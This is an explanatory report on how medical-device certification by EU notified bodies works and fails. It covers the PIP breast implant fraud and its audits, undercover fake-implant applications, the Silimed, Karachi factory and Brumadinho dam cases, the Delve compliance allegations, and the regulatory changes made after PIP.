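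The company must also tell the notified body before it makes a substantial change to its quality system, or a change to the hip that could affect safety. If the company wanted to buy polyethylene from a new supplier, for example, the notified body would decide whether to approve the change on the documents alone or carry out another audit. The company itself has to recognise when a change is important enough to report. In a survey by the Austrian National Public Health Institute, 9,724 applications by February 2026, about 30% of the total, were for changes to existing certificates.

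The European Commission's new time limits allow up to 140 days, again not counting interruptions, for a change that needs further assessment. That may be acceptable when a manufacturer switches to a new plastic supplier. But AI developers often update their models more than once every 140 days, so they could have several changes waiting for approval at once.

### Independence from a paying client

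The regulation has several rules to keep notified bodies independent of the manufacturers who pay them. Notified bodies may not sell consultancy to manufacturers or link their assessors' pay to the results of assessments. An assessor who used to work for a manufacturer can't assess it for three years after leaving. As a general rule, a lead auditor may not lead or attend audits of the same manufacturer for more than three years in a row. A new lead auditor may notice things the previous one had got used to, but usually works for the same notified body and has the same interest in keeping the client.

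These rules protect individual auditors from financial influence better than they protect the notified body as a business. The average notified body has about 260 clients, so losing a company with 120 employees would hardly matter to it, but losing a large manufacturer with hundreds of certificates would. This can influence decisions even if nobody offers a bribe, because managers know which clients bring in the most money.

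A client's influence also depends on how easily it can leave. When notified bodies are scarce and slow, manufacturers have little choice but to accept a strict one. The number of bodies for medical devices and diagnostics rose from 39 in March 2023 to 53 in February 2026, according to the Austrian National Public Health Institute. The increase should shorten queues, but it also makes it easier for a manufacturer to look for a more lenient auditor. Switching still takes time and effort, and the new body can ask why the client left.

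The new annual reports could add to the pressure. The first are due on 30 April 2028, according to *Annex VII* (2026), BSI's timeline of the new rules. Each notified body will have to publish how long its assessments take and what they cost, but the European Commission doesn't require it to publish how many nonconformities it finds or certificates it withdraws. Manufacturers will be able to use official figures to choose the fastest or cheapest body, but patients will have no comparable way to identify the most thorough one.

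## How did the PIP breast implant fraud pass its audits?

Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP), the French breast implant maker, gave its auditors false records for about nine years. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory regularly and approved the quality system every time. Like the auditor at the hip factory, TÜV Rheinland relied on records that the company provided.

Most of the public detail comes from two French authorities, the health ministry's Directorate General for Health (DGS) and AFSSAPS, which supervised medical devices at the time. Their February 2012 report, *État des lieux des contrôles opérés par les autorités sanitaires*, sets out letters, inspections and laboratory results in chronological order, sometimes day by day. AFSSAPS was partly investigating itself, because it could have inspected PIP between June 2001 and March 2010 but never did.

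### Two gels

Jean-Claude Mas founded PIP in 1991 in La Seyne-sur-Mer, France. The company's technical documentation stated that its silicone implants contained a medical gel from an American supplier, NuSil. The gel comes as two liquids, which the manufacturer mixes in a ratio of three to one. A catalyst then links some of the silicone molecules into a network that holds the remaining silicone oil in place.

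PIP filled most of its implants with its own mixture. According to the recipe it gave AFSSAPS in March 2010, a batch from before 2008 contained 29 kg of silicone oil, 1.35 kg of a reactive silicone and 415 g of Rhodorsil RTV 141, a product for protecting electronic components. Rhodorsil's maker prescribes ten parts of the product's first ingredient to one of its second, but PIP used about five to one, and later one to one. The suppliers had not intended any of these materials for medical use, and laboratories found that the gel had set only slightly or not at all. From the second half of 2007, PIP also left out a shell layer that slows leaks.

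The motive was money. Press reports quote Mas as telling police that his own gel cost €5 a litre and NuSil's €35, and that about three quarters of the implants contained his gel.

The sources disagree about when the fraud began and which implants it affected. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen date it to around 2000 and describe the choice of gel as random. Mas told inspectors that he had always used his own gel in smooth and textured implants and kept NuSil's for asymmetric, anatomical and micro-textured ones. In June 2010 a French expert commission heard that PIP had replaced the approved gel in all its implants before 2006 and had done so less consistently after that. Investigators couldn't settle the question from PIP's files, because the company had no written procedure for making its own gel and no reliable record of which implants contained it.

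### What TÜV examined

DGS and AFSSAPS list 13 TÜV audits of PIP between October 1996 and January 2010, totalling 31 days. Eight of these, totalling 22 days, took place from December 2001 onwards. At every audit after the first, which was preliminary, TÜV found that PIP's quality system met the requirements. The last audit took place on 25–27 January 2010, seven weeks before AFSSAPS found the fraud.

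TÜV also reviewed the product file. The EU moved breast implants into class III in 2003, which made this review compulsory, and TÜV issued a design certificate in March 2004. The approved design used NuSil's gel. A reviewer could confirm everything in such a file about that gel without learning what workers were putting into the implants.

The Court of Justice's *Judgment of the Court (First Chamber) of 16 February 2017* (2017) concerns a claim against TÜV by a German patient, Elisabeth Schmitt. The judges noted that TÜV made eight visits between 1998 and 2008, all announced in advance. (The French list has nine for those years.) In that period TÜV never inspected PIP's business records or ordered an inspection of the implants.

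PIP's deception suited this kind of audit. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen explain that the company kept its purchases of industrial silicone out of its books and falsified invoices so that it appeared to have bought the expected amount of medical gel. Its production records also listed NuSil's gel for implants that contained PIP's own gel. Mas reportedly told police that PIP had hidden the ingredients of its own gel from 1997 onwards. Announced visits gave staff time to do this.

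Tracing a PIP implant through the records, as the auditor did at the hip factory, would have turned up a production record listing NuSil's gel and an invoice showing that PIP had bought enough of it. A larger sample of records would have looked just as good.

In 2013 a French criminal court sentenced Mas to four years in prison for the fraud.

### Warnings outside the audits

Several people and organisations had reason to doubt PIP long before 2010, but each knew only part of the story.

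| Date | Warning | Who had it |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Anonymous letters about unreported incidents and recalled batches | The health ministry's hospitals directorate, the Toulon prosecutor |
| May–June 2000 | Inspection and warning letter from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about PIP's quality system | The FDA, PIP |
| June 2001 | Inspection that found weak control of raw materials | AFSSAPS, PIP |
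| August 2001 | Suspicion of a faulty quality system | The Australian regulator, AFSSAPS |
| May 2006 | 28 claims in Nottingham, England, about weak implant shells | The claimants and, by July 2008, PIP |
| 2008–2009 | Rising numbers of ruptures | Surgeons, AFSSAPS, PIP |
| November 2009 | Photographs of drums of unapproved material | An informant, AFSSAPS |
| Throughout | Use of industrial silicone | PIP's managers and the staff who mixed it |

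The FDA and TÜV reached different conclusions about the quality system at PIP's factory in 2000. The FDA inspected the factory in May, when it was tightening the rules for saline implants, and found that the system didn't meet FDA manufacturing rules. TÜV audited the factory in January and November and found the system satisfactory both times. The two applied different rules, and the FDA's letter was not about industrial gel, so it doesn't show that TÜV should have found the fraud in 2000. But the letter would have given TÜV a good reason to look harder.

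The French authorities did not know about the letter at the time. In September 2001 PIP sent AFSSAPS an account of its position in the United States that left out both the inspection and the letter. Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Fraude et défaillances le rapport PIP dévoile ses recommandations* lists the failure to pick up the American signal among the system's faults.

In June 2001, AFSSAPS inspectors came close to discovering the gel fraud when they found a batch in which PIP had mixed NuSil's two liquids in a ratio of 2.7 to 1 instead of 3 to 1. PIP called this a weighing error, recalled the batch and promised better checks, and AFSSAPS closed all its findings that December. During a separate dispute over a disinfectant, PIP sent AFSSAPS a summary of a TÜV audit that showed no particular risks. AFSSAPS then dropped its plan to suspend sales, noting that TÜV had accepted the process.

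After 2001, AFSSAPS left routine checks to TÜV. In 2009 it had the equivalent of five full-time inspectors for several thousand device manufacturers, and TÜV had made no complaint that would have led it to prioritise inspecting PIP. TÜV did not send its annual reports to AFSSAPS, and EU law did not require it to. Although the factory was in France, TÜV answered to the German authority that had designated it.

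Of those outside the company, surgeons had the best evidence. They sent AFSSAPS between 6 and 12 reports a year about PIP's implants from 2001 to 2007, then 34 in 2008 and 41 in 2009. One surgeon wrote in November 2008 and received no answer until March 2010. A doctor asked AFSSAPS what to do about PIP's requests to return ruptured implants. Surgeons who complied would have given the company back evidence that could have exposed it.

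Even so, the reported rupture rate looked similar to that of other manufacturers until 2009. AFSSAPS waited for sales figures before analysing the 2008 reports, so it didn't see the rise until mid-2009. Surgeons also left many ruptures unreported. In the 21 months after the ban, AFSSAPS received 11 times as many incident reports as in the previous nine years, many of them about ruptures from 2008 and 2009. But a surgeon at the Institut Curie, a cancer hospital in Paris, told Le Quotidien du Médecin that before 2009 nothing in the condition of its 815 PIP patients pointed to a defect.

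### How AFSSAPS found the fraud

In October 2009 the surgeon who had received no answer wrote again by registered letter, reporting 13 destroyed PIP implants. A month later an informant's photographs reached AFSSAPS through one of its outside experts. They showed drums of raw material that did not come from NuSil, and one label carried PIP's name and town. In December another surgeon told the head of AFSSAPS about unusually early ruptures.

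AFSSAPS called PIP to a meeting that month and asked where its raw materials came from. PIP replied that complaints had risen because sales had risen, and in January it sent documents that mentioned only NuSil's gel. In February, staff noticed that parts of PIP's answers did not match, so AFSSAPS decided to inspect. The exchanges therefore helped, although *Les prothèses mammaires implantables PIP* (2013), a later report by ANSM, which replaced AFSSAPS, describes them as fruitless.

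The inspection department gave PIP five days' notice. It did not suspect fraud, although AFSSAPS had received the photographs more than three months earlier. On 15 March 2010, the day before the visit, someone showed the inspector a photograph of drums labelled Silop, a brand of industrial silicone. He and a colleague who specialised in devices discovered the fraud on their second day at the factory. They stayed a third day to impound every implant on the site, and Mas admitted to using his own gel.

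AFSSAPS suspended sales on 29 March, and TÜV withdrew all of PIP's certificates on 6 April. TÜV's three-day audit in January had missed the fraud, which AFSSAPS found in two days. The most obvious difference is that the AFSSAPS inspector had seen a picture of what to look for.

### How many women, and how many ruptures?

Verbruggen and van Leeuwen report that hundreds of thousands of women worldwide had PIP implants, including about 30,000 in France. A woman had to have her implants removed to find out which gel they contained.

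The measured rupture rates vary widely, partly because researchers counted in different ways. DGS and AFSSAPS report these surveys:

| Group | Implants | Ruptures | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All implants placed by 11 surgeons | 10,924 | 130 | 1.2% |
| Women whom six surgeons examined again | about 1,780 | 31 | 1.7% |
| Women whom one large hospital examined again | about 1,023 | 25 | 2.4% |
| Patients at Rouen University Hospital | 192 | 23 | 12% |

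The 1.2% is probably too low, because it includes women whom the surgeons never saw again, and a ruptured implant often causes no symptoms. The rates for women who came back could be too high if those with problems were more likely to return. Individual surgeons reported rates from 0% to 11%. PIP's uneven production may explain part of that range, since laboratories found large differences between batches.

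Of the 1,379 implant ruptures the French agency had recorded by the end of January 2012, 55% happened within five years of the operation, according to ANSM. PIP had told AFSSAPS in 2000 that its implants would last at least ten years. In a later ANSM count, 46% of ruptures happened within five years and 83% within eight. These are shares of reported ruptures, so they don't show how likely an implant was to fail.

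The gel was an irritant. All four samples that AFSSAPS tested caused inflammation when injected under the skin of rabbits, which is consistent with what doctors saw in some patients. The tests did not establish that the gel damages DNA, and France's National Cancer Institute found no evidence of a higher cancer risk than with other implants.

### Would another check have exposed the fraud?

An unannounced visit would probably have had a fair chance of catching PIP with the wrong drums in the mixing room, and a much better one if the auditor had known what to look for. DGS and AFSSAPS are more doubtful. The English summary of their report, *Situation update of the controls regarding the Poly Implant Prothèse company*, says there is no obvious reason to think even a surprise inspection would have worked against such an elaborate fraud. This conclusion also excuses AFSSAPS for not inspecting,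 and it fits poorly with what happened in 2010, when an inspector found the fraud despite giving five days' notice, although PIP was in insolvency proceedings by then and may have become careless. DGS and AFSSAPS still recommend more unannounced inspections.

AFSSAPS tested PIP's implants but did not detect the fraud. Its laboratory concluded in April 2003 that the samples contained only NuSil's gel. If three quarters of the implants contained the wrong gel, testing one chosen at random would have had a 75% chance of exposing PIP, and testing three would have had a 98% chance.

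AFSSAPS had asked PIP to send it five implants. If Mas's figure of three quarters already held in 2001, the chance that five randomly chosen implants would all contain the approved gel was about one in a thousand (0.25⁵). PIP may well have picked which ones to send. It may also have been using less of its own gel at the time, or the tests may have been unable to distinguish the gels. In 2010 AFSSAPS's laboratory found that gas chromatography, which separates small molecules, could identify the gel PIP made after 2008 but not the earlier one. A second method, which sorts larger molecules by size, identified both.

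Testing one implant would therefore have detected the fraud only if the auditor had taken it from the shelf, avoided the models that contained NuSil's gel, and used the right chemical test. Mechanical tests would have been much less useful. In 2010, PIP's smooth implants passed tests of fatigue and permanent stretching, and were borderline on how far the shell could stretch before breaking.

Schmitt argued that the delivery notes and invoices would have shown TÜV that PIP was not using an approved silicone. This is doubtful, because PIP had falsified its invoices. An auditor who read them at the factory would have found purchases of NuSil's gel in about the right quantity and, presumably, at the right price. DGS and AFSSAPS recommend looking at what a company pays for its raw materials, since a low price can point to a poor product. This check works when a manufacturer records its cheap purchases,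 but PIP kept its own off the books. A comparison of the invoices with bank statements would have been harder to pass, because PIP would have needed to show payments for gel it never bought.

TÜV could have asked NuSil how many kilograms of silicone it had delivered to PIP each year. PIP couldn't alter NuSil's sales records, so it could have done little to falsify the answer without persuading NuSil to lie. TÜV could have made this check without suspecting industrial silicone or knowing who sold it. NuSil might have refused to discuss a customer, but TÜV could have made PIP's written permission a condition of the certificate. EU law already let notified bodies such as TÜV require manufacturers to provide any information they could justify needing, and visit suppliers in justified cases.

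Auditors would then have needed to compare NuSil's figure with the amount of gel PIP required for the implants it sold. To use invented sales figures, suppose PIP sold 100,000 silicone implants in a year, each containing 300 g of gel, so that it needed 30 tonnes. If a quarter of the implants contained NuSil's gel, NuSil would have delivered 7.5 tonnes, leaving 22.5 tonnes unexplained. Stock left over from the previous year could account for some of this gap once, but not every year, and production waste would widen it.

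This comparison fails if the auditor takes both figures from PIP's books, because the false invoices would make the two figures match. DGS and AFSSAPS recommend that inspectors routinely reconcile raw materials with finished products, but with a company like PIP the purchase figure has to come from the supplier. PIP could also have understated its sales, but it blamed its growing number of complaints on growing sales, and lower sales figures would have made its complaint rate look worse.

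The same invented figures illustrate how much PIP had to hide. A batch made to its pre-2008 recipe weighed about 30.8 kg, so 22.5 tonnes would take about 730 batches, or about three every working day. They would use 21 tonnes of silicone oil, enough to fill more than 100 drums of 200 kg each. False invoices for the same amount of NuSil's gel, at Mas's price of €35 a litre, would total nearly €800,000 a year, none of which would have left PIP's bank account.

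Asking NuSil how much silicone it had sold to PIP, and comparing the answer with PIP's implant sales, looks the most likely of these checks to have exposed the fraud, and it would have been cheap. An unannounced visit or a properly chosen sample would have had a reasonable chance of exposing it. Reading only the invoices would probably have reassured the auditor.

### TÜV's defence

TÜV Rheinland's defence is that PIP deceived it too. A German appeal court largely agreed in 2014. According to Verbruggen and van Leeuwen, it held that the fraud was so advanced that nobody could have expected TÜV to discover it with the powers it had. According to the Court of Justice, the appeal court also considered regular announced visits sufficient unless something suggested improper production. Other courts have since taken different views of TÜV's duties and liability.

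AFSSAPS's record supports TÜV on this point. Its inspectors spent two days in the factory in 2001, looked at production records and identified no filling gel other than NuSil's. Its laboratory then tested implants and reached the same conclusion. AFSSAPS was a public authority with no financial interest in keeping PIP as a client, and it was deceived too, so TÜV's dependence on PIP's fees can't be the whole explanation.

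The claim that the fraud was elaborate is a weaker part of the defence. PIP took great care over its paperwork, but DGS and AFSSAPS describe the production as makeshift, with workers mixing industrial silicone in varying proportions and without written instructions. The fraud was hard to detect for an auditor who relied on PIP's documents, but TÜV could have looked for evidence elsewhere. In more than 12 years as PIP's notified body, TÜV apparently never asked NuSil how much gel it had sold to PIP.

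TÜV can reply that this is hindsight. The rules didn't require it to contact suppliers, and doing so for every material and client would have been expensive and usually found nothing. But PIP's implants had one main ingredient with one approved supplier, so TÜV would only have needed to write to that supplier once a year.

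## What other failures of certification are documented?

PIP hid its industrial silicone from its auditors, so its case doesn't show what auditors do when the file itself contains evidence of danger. In 2012 and 2014, journalists tested this by taking files for dangerous invented implants to notified bodies, several of which were willing to approve them. In other cases, a certifier found a fault in products it had already certified, or approved a factory or a dam shortly before people died there. None of these cases involved false records kept up for as long as PIP's, but the certifiers were in the same commercial position as TÜV Rheinland.

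### Two invented implants

In 2012, reporters from the BMJ, a medical journal, and the Daily Telegraph, a British newspaper, invented an artificial hip called the Changi TMH. They modelled it on a hip that its maker had recalled worldwide for safety reasons. In this type of hip, a metal ball moves in a metal socket, and the rubbing can release metal ions into the body. The reporters went undercover and presented the hip to 14 notified bodies in five countries (Medical Xpress, *BMJ and Daily Telegraph's fake hip exposes failing European device regulation*, 2012).

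They lied about having a product but disclosed its main hazard. The dossier described tests in which the hip produced potentially toxic levels of metal ions, and the design passed anyway, according to Medindia's *Joint study finds EU agencies responsible for safety of medical devices more*. A more careful reader could have caught this without a supplier's records or a surprise visit.

The application got as far as provisional approval, first in Slovakia and then in the Czech Republic. Newcastle University's *Telegraph reports on undercover investigation* adds that a representative of one notified body told the reporters that the body was on the manufacturer's side, not the patients'. The hip existed only on paper and was never sold or implanted.

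The reporters' search also led to a meeting in a Seoul office block with an organisation that offered European certification, which Cohen (2012) describes in *Manufacturers offered helping hand with EU approval*. Building Better Healthcare's *Undercover probe reveals continuing failures in medical device regulations* reports that a representative of the Slovakian body boasted that he had never had an application rejected. The boast is more worrying because that body provisionally approved a hip implant whose test results indicated toxicity. By itself it proves little, since a strict body can also avoid rejections by sending weak files back until the manufacturer has fixed them.

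Two years later, in a cruder test, the Dutch television journalist Jet Schouten presented the plastic net from a bag of mandarins as a surgical mesh for women with prolapse, a condition in which the pelvic organs slip out of place. She also wrote a technical file full of deliberate design flaws. Her team secretly filmed notified bodies discussing the product, and none of them spotted a problem, according to *Leading manufacturer exits vaginal mesh market* by the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists (ICIJ). ICIJ later built on her work in the Implant Files, a 2018 investigation by more than 250 journalists.

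*Implant Files : les autorités sanitaires s'expliquent*, in Le Quotidien du Médecin, reports that Schouten approached three bodies about a mesh and received three approvals in principle, though she did not sell it.

Both sets of journalists received only an approval in principle, not a certificate. They stopped before any factory inspection and had no factory to show. A notified body could argue that its staff were giving a possible client a first impression and would have caught the flaws in a full review. That is plausible for the mesh, which staff discussed in a meeting, but less so for the hip, because its dossier contained the damaging test results.

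### Particles on certified implants

The Brazilian company Silimed made breast implants and thousands of other silicone products. Its notified body was TÜV SÜD, a German company separate from PIP's auditor, TÜV Rheinland. In September 2015, TÜV SÜD inspected the factory and found particles on the surfaces of some devices, according to RAPS's *MHRA Calls for Continued Quarantine of Silimed Implants*. The certificate for all of Silimed's devices was then suspended across Europe.

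The inspectors were checking whether the factory still met the requirements for its certificate. Consulting Room's *Silimed Breast Implants Have CE Certificate Suspended* reports that they had found it met all of them at the previous inspection, in March 2014. Either the contamination began in the 18 months between the two inspections or the inspectors missed it the first time. Nobody appears to have accused Silimed of fraud.

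Silimed denied that its products were contaminated and criticised the regulators' criteria for how many particles should count as a problem. RAPS's *Fallout Continues from MHRA Suspension* also quotes a financial analyst who called the suspension "draconian" and suspected that the authorities were reacting to their failure over PIP.

European authorities later commissioned tests from RIVM, the Dutch public health institute, which indicated that the risk to patients was low. MHRA's *Final update* (2018), a notice from the British medical device regulator, also confirms that Silimed's implants had not been on sale in the EU since 2015. Silimed's case therefore differs from PIP's, in which auditors overlooked a dangerous product. An audit of Silimed found a real or suspected production fault, and the company lost its European market for at least three years over what turned out to be a small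 risk. TÜV SÜD could hardly have known in September 2015 that the risk was small, and suspending sales during testing was a reasonable precaution.

### Certificates before two disasters

The certifier in Karachi applied a private standard for working conditions, and the one in Brumadinho assessed a dam in Brazil. EU product law did not govern their work, and neither was acting as a notified body. The cases are still useful because both certifiers belonged to large companies that sell many kinds of certification.

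On 11 September 2012 a fire at the Ali Enterprises garment factory in Karachi, Pakistan, killed more than 250 workers. Three weeks earlier, on 20 August, the Italian company RINA had certified the factory under SA8000, a voluntary standard for decent working conditions. The certification date comes from *Q & A* (2012) by Social Accountability International, which owns the standard.

RINA was supposed to check working conditions, including fire safety. Survivors, unions and campaigners complained to the Italian government in 2018 that RINA should have noticed child labour, forced overtime and deficient fire systems. RINA (2018) replied that the factory had complied at the time of the audit, two months before the fire, and had apparently stopped complying afterwards.

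This defence works better for some hazards than for others. Somebody can unlock a gate for an audit and lock it again the next day, but iron grilles on a window would probably stay in place. In June 2026, defence lawyers in a criminal case over the fire told Pakistan's Supreme Court that three gates had been locked and that iron grilles on the windows had stopped workers escaping. If the grilles were in place during the audit, RINA's auditors could have seen them.

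Dawn's *SC acquits 2 MQM workers in Baldia factory fire case* (2026) reports that the court in that case overturned two men's convictions on 10 June 2026. They had been under sentence of death since 2020 for setting the factory on fire. The court gave them the benefit of the doubt and postponed its detailed reasons. The ruling concerned arson, not RINA's audit. Even if the fire was arson, the exits would still have affected how many people got out.

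The Italian complaint produced no binding result. OECD Watch, a network of campaign groups that tracks complaints against multinational companies, reports that mediators helped the parties draft a settlement, which RINA refused to sign. In December 2020 the Italian authorities recommended that RINA make a humanitarian gesture towards the families without admitting liability. By August 2022 RINA had given money to a school in Lahore but nothing to the families. It maintained that it had not caused the accident.

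Doubts about SA8000 audits later spread beyond RINA. After allegations of conflicts of interest between auditors, consultants and certified companies, the standard's accreditation agency visited certifiers in India. It then suspended the Indian accreditation of RINA, TÜV Rheinland, Bureau Veritas and SGS. Social Accountability International's *Details on SA8000 Certification Body Suspensions in India* (2022) records that the agency had lifted all four suspensions by June 2023.

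On 25 January 2019, a dam holding back waste from an iron ore mine run by the mining company Vale collapsed at Brumadinho, killing 270 people. A Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD had declared the dam stable in September 2018. The main accusation is that the certifier knew about the danger.

Engineers express a dam's stability as a safety factor, the strength holding the slope in place divided by the load pushing it to slide. A slope with a factor of 1 is about to fail, so engineers require a margin above 1. TÜV SÜD's subsidiary had to determine whether the dam had enough margin.

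The most detailed accusations come from ECCHR's *Dammbruch von Brumadinho* (2026). ECCHR is a human rights organisation that helped file a criminal complaint against a TÜV SÜD employee, so it isn't a neutral source. By its account, several other firms had refused to certify the dam because of safety defects. Internal emails suggest that staff at TÜV SÜD's subsidiary were afraid of losing Vale's business if they also refused. Criminal investigators concluded that the staff then lowered their measurement standards until the dam reached the required safety factor.

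If that is right, an outsider who repeated the calculation with the same method would have got the same passing figure. An auditor would have needed to ask why the method had changed and whether anyone had tried the old one first. The refusals also matter, because a client needs only one firm to agree. If five firms each have an independent 20% chance of approving an unsafe dam, a client who asks all five has a 67% chance of at least one approval.

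Vale initially called the Brumadinho dam collapse an unforeseeable accident. TÜV SÜD expressed condolences but has not accepted responsibility or offered compensation, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *TÜV SÜD criminal investigation in Germany re role in Brumadinho dam collapse*.

The courts have not yet decided who was to blame. Brazilian prosecutors charged two companies and 16 people in 2020. Hearings began in February 2026 and are scheduled until May 2027. Agência Brasil's *Former Vale head faces retrial over Brumadinho tragedy* (2026) reports that a higher court reopened the case against Vale's former chief executive in April 2026. Costa's *Brumadinho* (2026) reports that three TÜV SÜD engineers and one from Vale also asked the court to throw out the criminal case, which includes charges of intentional homicide. On 16 June the court unanimously rejected the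 appeal by Felipe Figueiredo Rocha, the Vale engineer, according to the prosecutors' summary in MPF's *Informativo 5/2026* (2026). The court found no reason to stop the trial but did not rule on his guilt.

More than 1,500 people are suing TÜV SÜD in Munich for about €600 million. They argue that if the company had refused to certify the Brumadinho dam, evacuations and public warnings would have followed. After three days of hearings in May 2026, the court announced that it would hear a technical expert and witnesses, including TÜV SÜD employees, according to the claimants' law firm, Pogust Goodhead (*Brumadinho dam collapse claim progresses following three days hearing in Munich*, 2026). Nascimento (2026) reports in *Engenheiros que atestaram estabilidade de barragem da Vale em Brumadinho serão ouvidos* that the engineers who certified the dam are due to give evidence in Munich. German prosecutors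 expect to finish a separate criminal investigation by early 2027.

### Security reports and the Delve allegations

Software companies often have to show customers that they protect data. Many use a SOC 2 report or an ISO 27001 certificate. In a SOC 2 report, an outside accounting firm describes a company's security controls and gives an opinion on them. ISO 27001 is the international standard for managing information security. Preparing for these audits is tedious, and start-ups such as Delve sell software to automate it.

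In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower accused Delve of fabricating the evidence for such audits and sending customers to audit firms that approved the reports without real checks. IANS's *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026) summarises the claims and treats them as unproven. In the article *Delve*, the whistleblower, writing as deepdelver, published a leaked spreadsheet and a collection of leaked reports, and also accused the company of hosting web pages that list security measures its customers never put in place.

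Delve disputes the claims. According to Inc.'s *The Delve Scandal*, the company says its customers' reports are similar because they use standard industry templates. The article also reports that several customers, including the AI companies Lovable and Wispr Flow, have announced they are moving to rival platforms. Customers may leave to protect their own reputations, so their departure doesn't establish that the accusations are true.

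Templates could reasonably explain some of the similarity, since two companies that both require a second login step could properly describe it in the same words. A template would not explain an auditor's conclusion written before the auditor had seen any evidence, which is another accusation listed in Captain Compliance's *The Delve Scandal*. (Captain Compliance itself sells compliance services.) An investigator could check this by comparing the date of each draft conclusion with the dates when the customer supplied its evidence.

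PIP's managers knew what was in the implants, but if the allegations against Delve are true, some of its customers may have believed they had passed a real audit. IANS warns that those customers could still face legal liability for relying on flawed reports.

### The missing denominator

These cases show that certification can fail in several ways, but not how often it fails. An error rate is the number of wrong certificates divided by the total. The Austrian National Public Health Institute counted 18,010 device certificates, which gives a total for part of the field, but nobody seems to have counted how many of those are wrong.

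Known scandals are a poor guide to how often certification fails, because they include only the failures that someone discovered. If five of the 18,010 certificates were found to be seriously wrong, the known error rate would be about 0.03%. But if investigators discover only one in every 100 wrong certificates, the true number would be 500, or 2.8%. A low discovery rate is plausible, since PIP escaped detection for years.

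The number of failures also depends on the unit counted. PIP could count as one bad quality system, several favourable audits, or a very large number of implants. An error rate should also include the opposite mistakes, such as refusing or suspending a certificate for a safe product, which rarely become scandals.

The undercover tests involved few bodies. Schouten got approval in principle from all three she approached. Even if she had picked them at random, three approvals in a row would happen 5% of the time if each body had only a 37% chance of approving the mesh (0.37³ ≈ 0.05), so her result is consistent with an approval rate anywhere from about 37% to 100%. The hip reporters approached 14 of the 78 notified bodies that existed in 2012. If only four of the 78 had been lenient, a random 14 would still have included at least one of them about 55% of the time. The reporters therefore showed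 that a determined manufacturer could find a lenient body, which is itself a problem, but not that the typical body was lenient.

An undercover test also measures the chance that a bad application passes, which is different from the share of certificates that are bad. Suppose notified bodies approve half of all dangerous products and every safe one. If 10 of 1,000 applications are for dangerous products, 5 of the 995 resulting certificates will be wrong, or 0.5%. If 100 are dangerous, the share rises to 5.3%, even though the bodies are just as careful. Official inspections of notified bodies and experiments on auditors provide other evidence, but they don't count wrong certificates directly either.

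RIVM reviewed the technical documentation for mesh implants, the closest thing to a direct check on real products, and found shortcomings. Manufacturers said they were improving their files, and some reported that their notified bodies had audited them again and found the files compliant. A gap in a file does not mean the mesh is dangerous. RIVM also looked at only one type of product, so its findings don't give an error rate for certificates in general.

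Choosing certificates at random and having a second, independent team repeat the assessments would give a better estimate. If the team found no serious errors in 300 of the original assessments, the rule of three would put the error rate below about 1%, with 95% confidence. If each factory visit took ten auditor-days, as the two auditors' visit to the hip factory did, the visits would take 3,000 auditor-days, or roughly a year's work for 14 people. The second team would also have to look beyond each company's own records, or it would count a manufacturer like PIP as correctly certified.

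## What did lawmakers and courts change after PIP?

When TÜV Rheinland audited PIP, EU law already allowed it to arrive unannounced, have implants tested and ask for purchase records. The Medical Devices Directive, the 1993 law then in force, left most of these checks to the notified body's judgement. Lawmakers have since made them compulsory for new certificates. Courts in Germany and France had to decide whether TÜV should have carried out the checks anyway.

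### Unannounced audits

The European Commission's *Commission Recommendation of 24 September 2013 on the audits and assessments* (2013) gave the first detailed instructions. It was not binding and expressly created no new obligations. But it asked member states to consider a notified body's readiness to make unannounced audits when deciding whether to designate it, so a body that ignored the advice put its business at risk.

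The Commission wanted an unannounced audit at least every third year, and more often for high-risk devices or where there was reason for suspicion. At least two auditors should spend at least a day on site. They should take a recently made device, preferably straight from the production line, and check it against the technical documentation. They should also look closely at two critical processes, one likely to go wrong and one especially important for safety. If a supplier does the important work, the auditors can visit the supplier unannounced instead.

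For the riskiest devices, the notified body should also arrange tests on samples from at least three device types, or from one type in every hundred if the manufacturer makes more than 99. For a manufacturer with 600 types, that means testing six.

Surprise visits need preparation. An auditor may need a visa to reach a factory in another country, which usually requires an invitation from the company. The Commission therefore advised notified bodies to collect invitations in advance, with the dates left blank. Manufacturers should tell the body when they will not be making the device, so that auditors don't arrive at an idle factory. They also pay for the visit, including the tests and any security the auditors need.

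PIP could have exploited a weakness in the product tests. The notified body normally checks that the test procedure in the manufacturer's own file is sound, then follows it. The manufacturer's staff may carry out the test while the auditors watch. An auditor who did not suspect PIP's gel would have had little reason to ask for the chemical test needed to identify it.

Another of the Commission's instructions fits the PIP case much better. Where swapping a raw material could be dangerous, auditors should compare the quantity of approved material the company bought with the quantity of finished products. This is reconciliation, which means comparing two records of the same activity to find what one leaves out. The Commission did not insist that the purchase figure come from the supplier.

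### Inspecting the notified bodies

On the same day, the Commission adopted a binding law on the notified bodies themselves, Implementing Regulation 920/2013. Until then, each country had designated and supervised its own bodies. A lenient authority could let a weak body certify products for the whole European market, and authorities elsewhere had little say. The new law introduced joint inspections. Assessors from other member states and the Commission accompany the national authority when it examines a body that wants a designation. The 2017 Medical Device Regulation kept this arrangement and required every notified body to apply again.

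The number of notified bodies for medical devices fell from 78 in 2012 to 39 in March 2023, even with diagnostics included, before partly recovering. Stricter inspectors explain at most part of the decline. British bodies lost their status when the United Kingdom left the single market, and some others merged or decided that the new designation was not worth the effort. These totals also don't show when a body keeps its designation but loses the right to certify certain products.

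### What became compulsory

The 2017 regulation, which has applied since May 2021, made the main parts of the recommendation law. Verbruggen and van Leeuwen point out that it includes every duty that Elisabeth Schmitt, the German patient who sued TÜV, claimed notified bodies already had, including carrying out unannounced audits and comparing materials with output.

However, the compulsory minimum is one unannounced audit every five years, whereas the Commission had recommended one every three years in 2013. French criminal investigators found that PIP used its own gel from October 2002, so the fraud lasted about seven and a half years. A three-year rule would have guaranteed at least two surprise visits in that time, and a five-year rule only one. If each visit had a 50% chance of exposing the gel, the chance of discovery would have been 75% with two visits and 50% with one. Both rules keep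 the annual announced audits, but PIP had learned to prepare for those.

### Delays, fees and simplification

Stricter rules and fewer notified bodies led to queues for certification. In March 2023, lawmakers gave manufacturers of many older devices until the end of 2027 or 2028, depending on the risk class, to get certificates under the new regulation. They feared that hospitals would otherwise run short of devices that had been in use for years. The delay also had a safety drawback, because it kept products on sale with certificates issued under the old rules.

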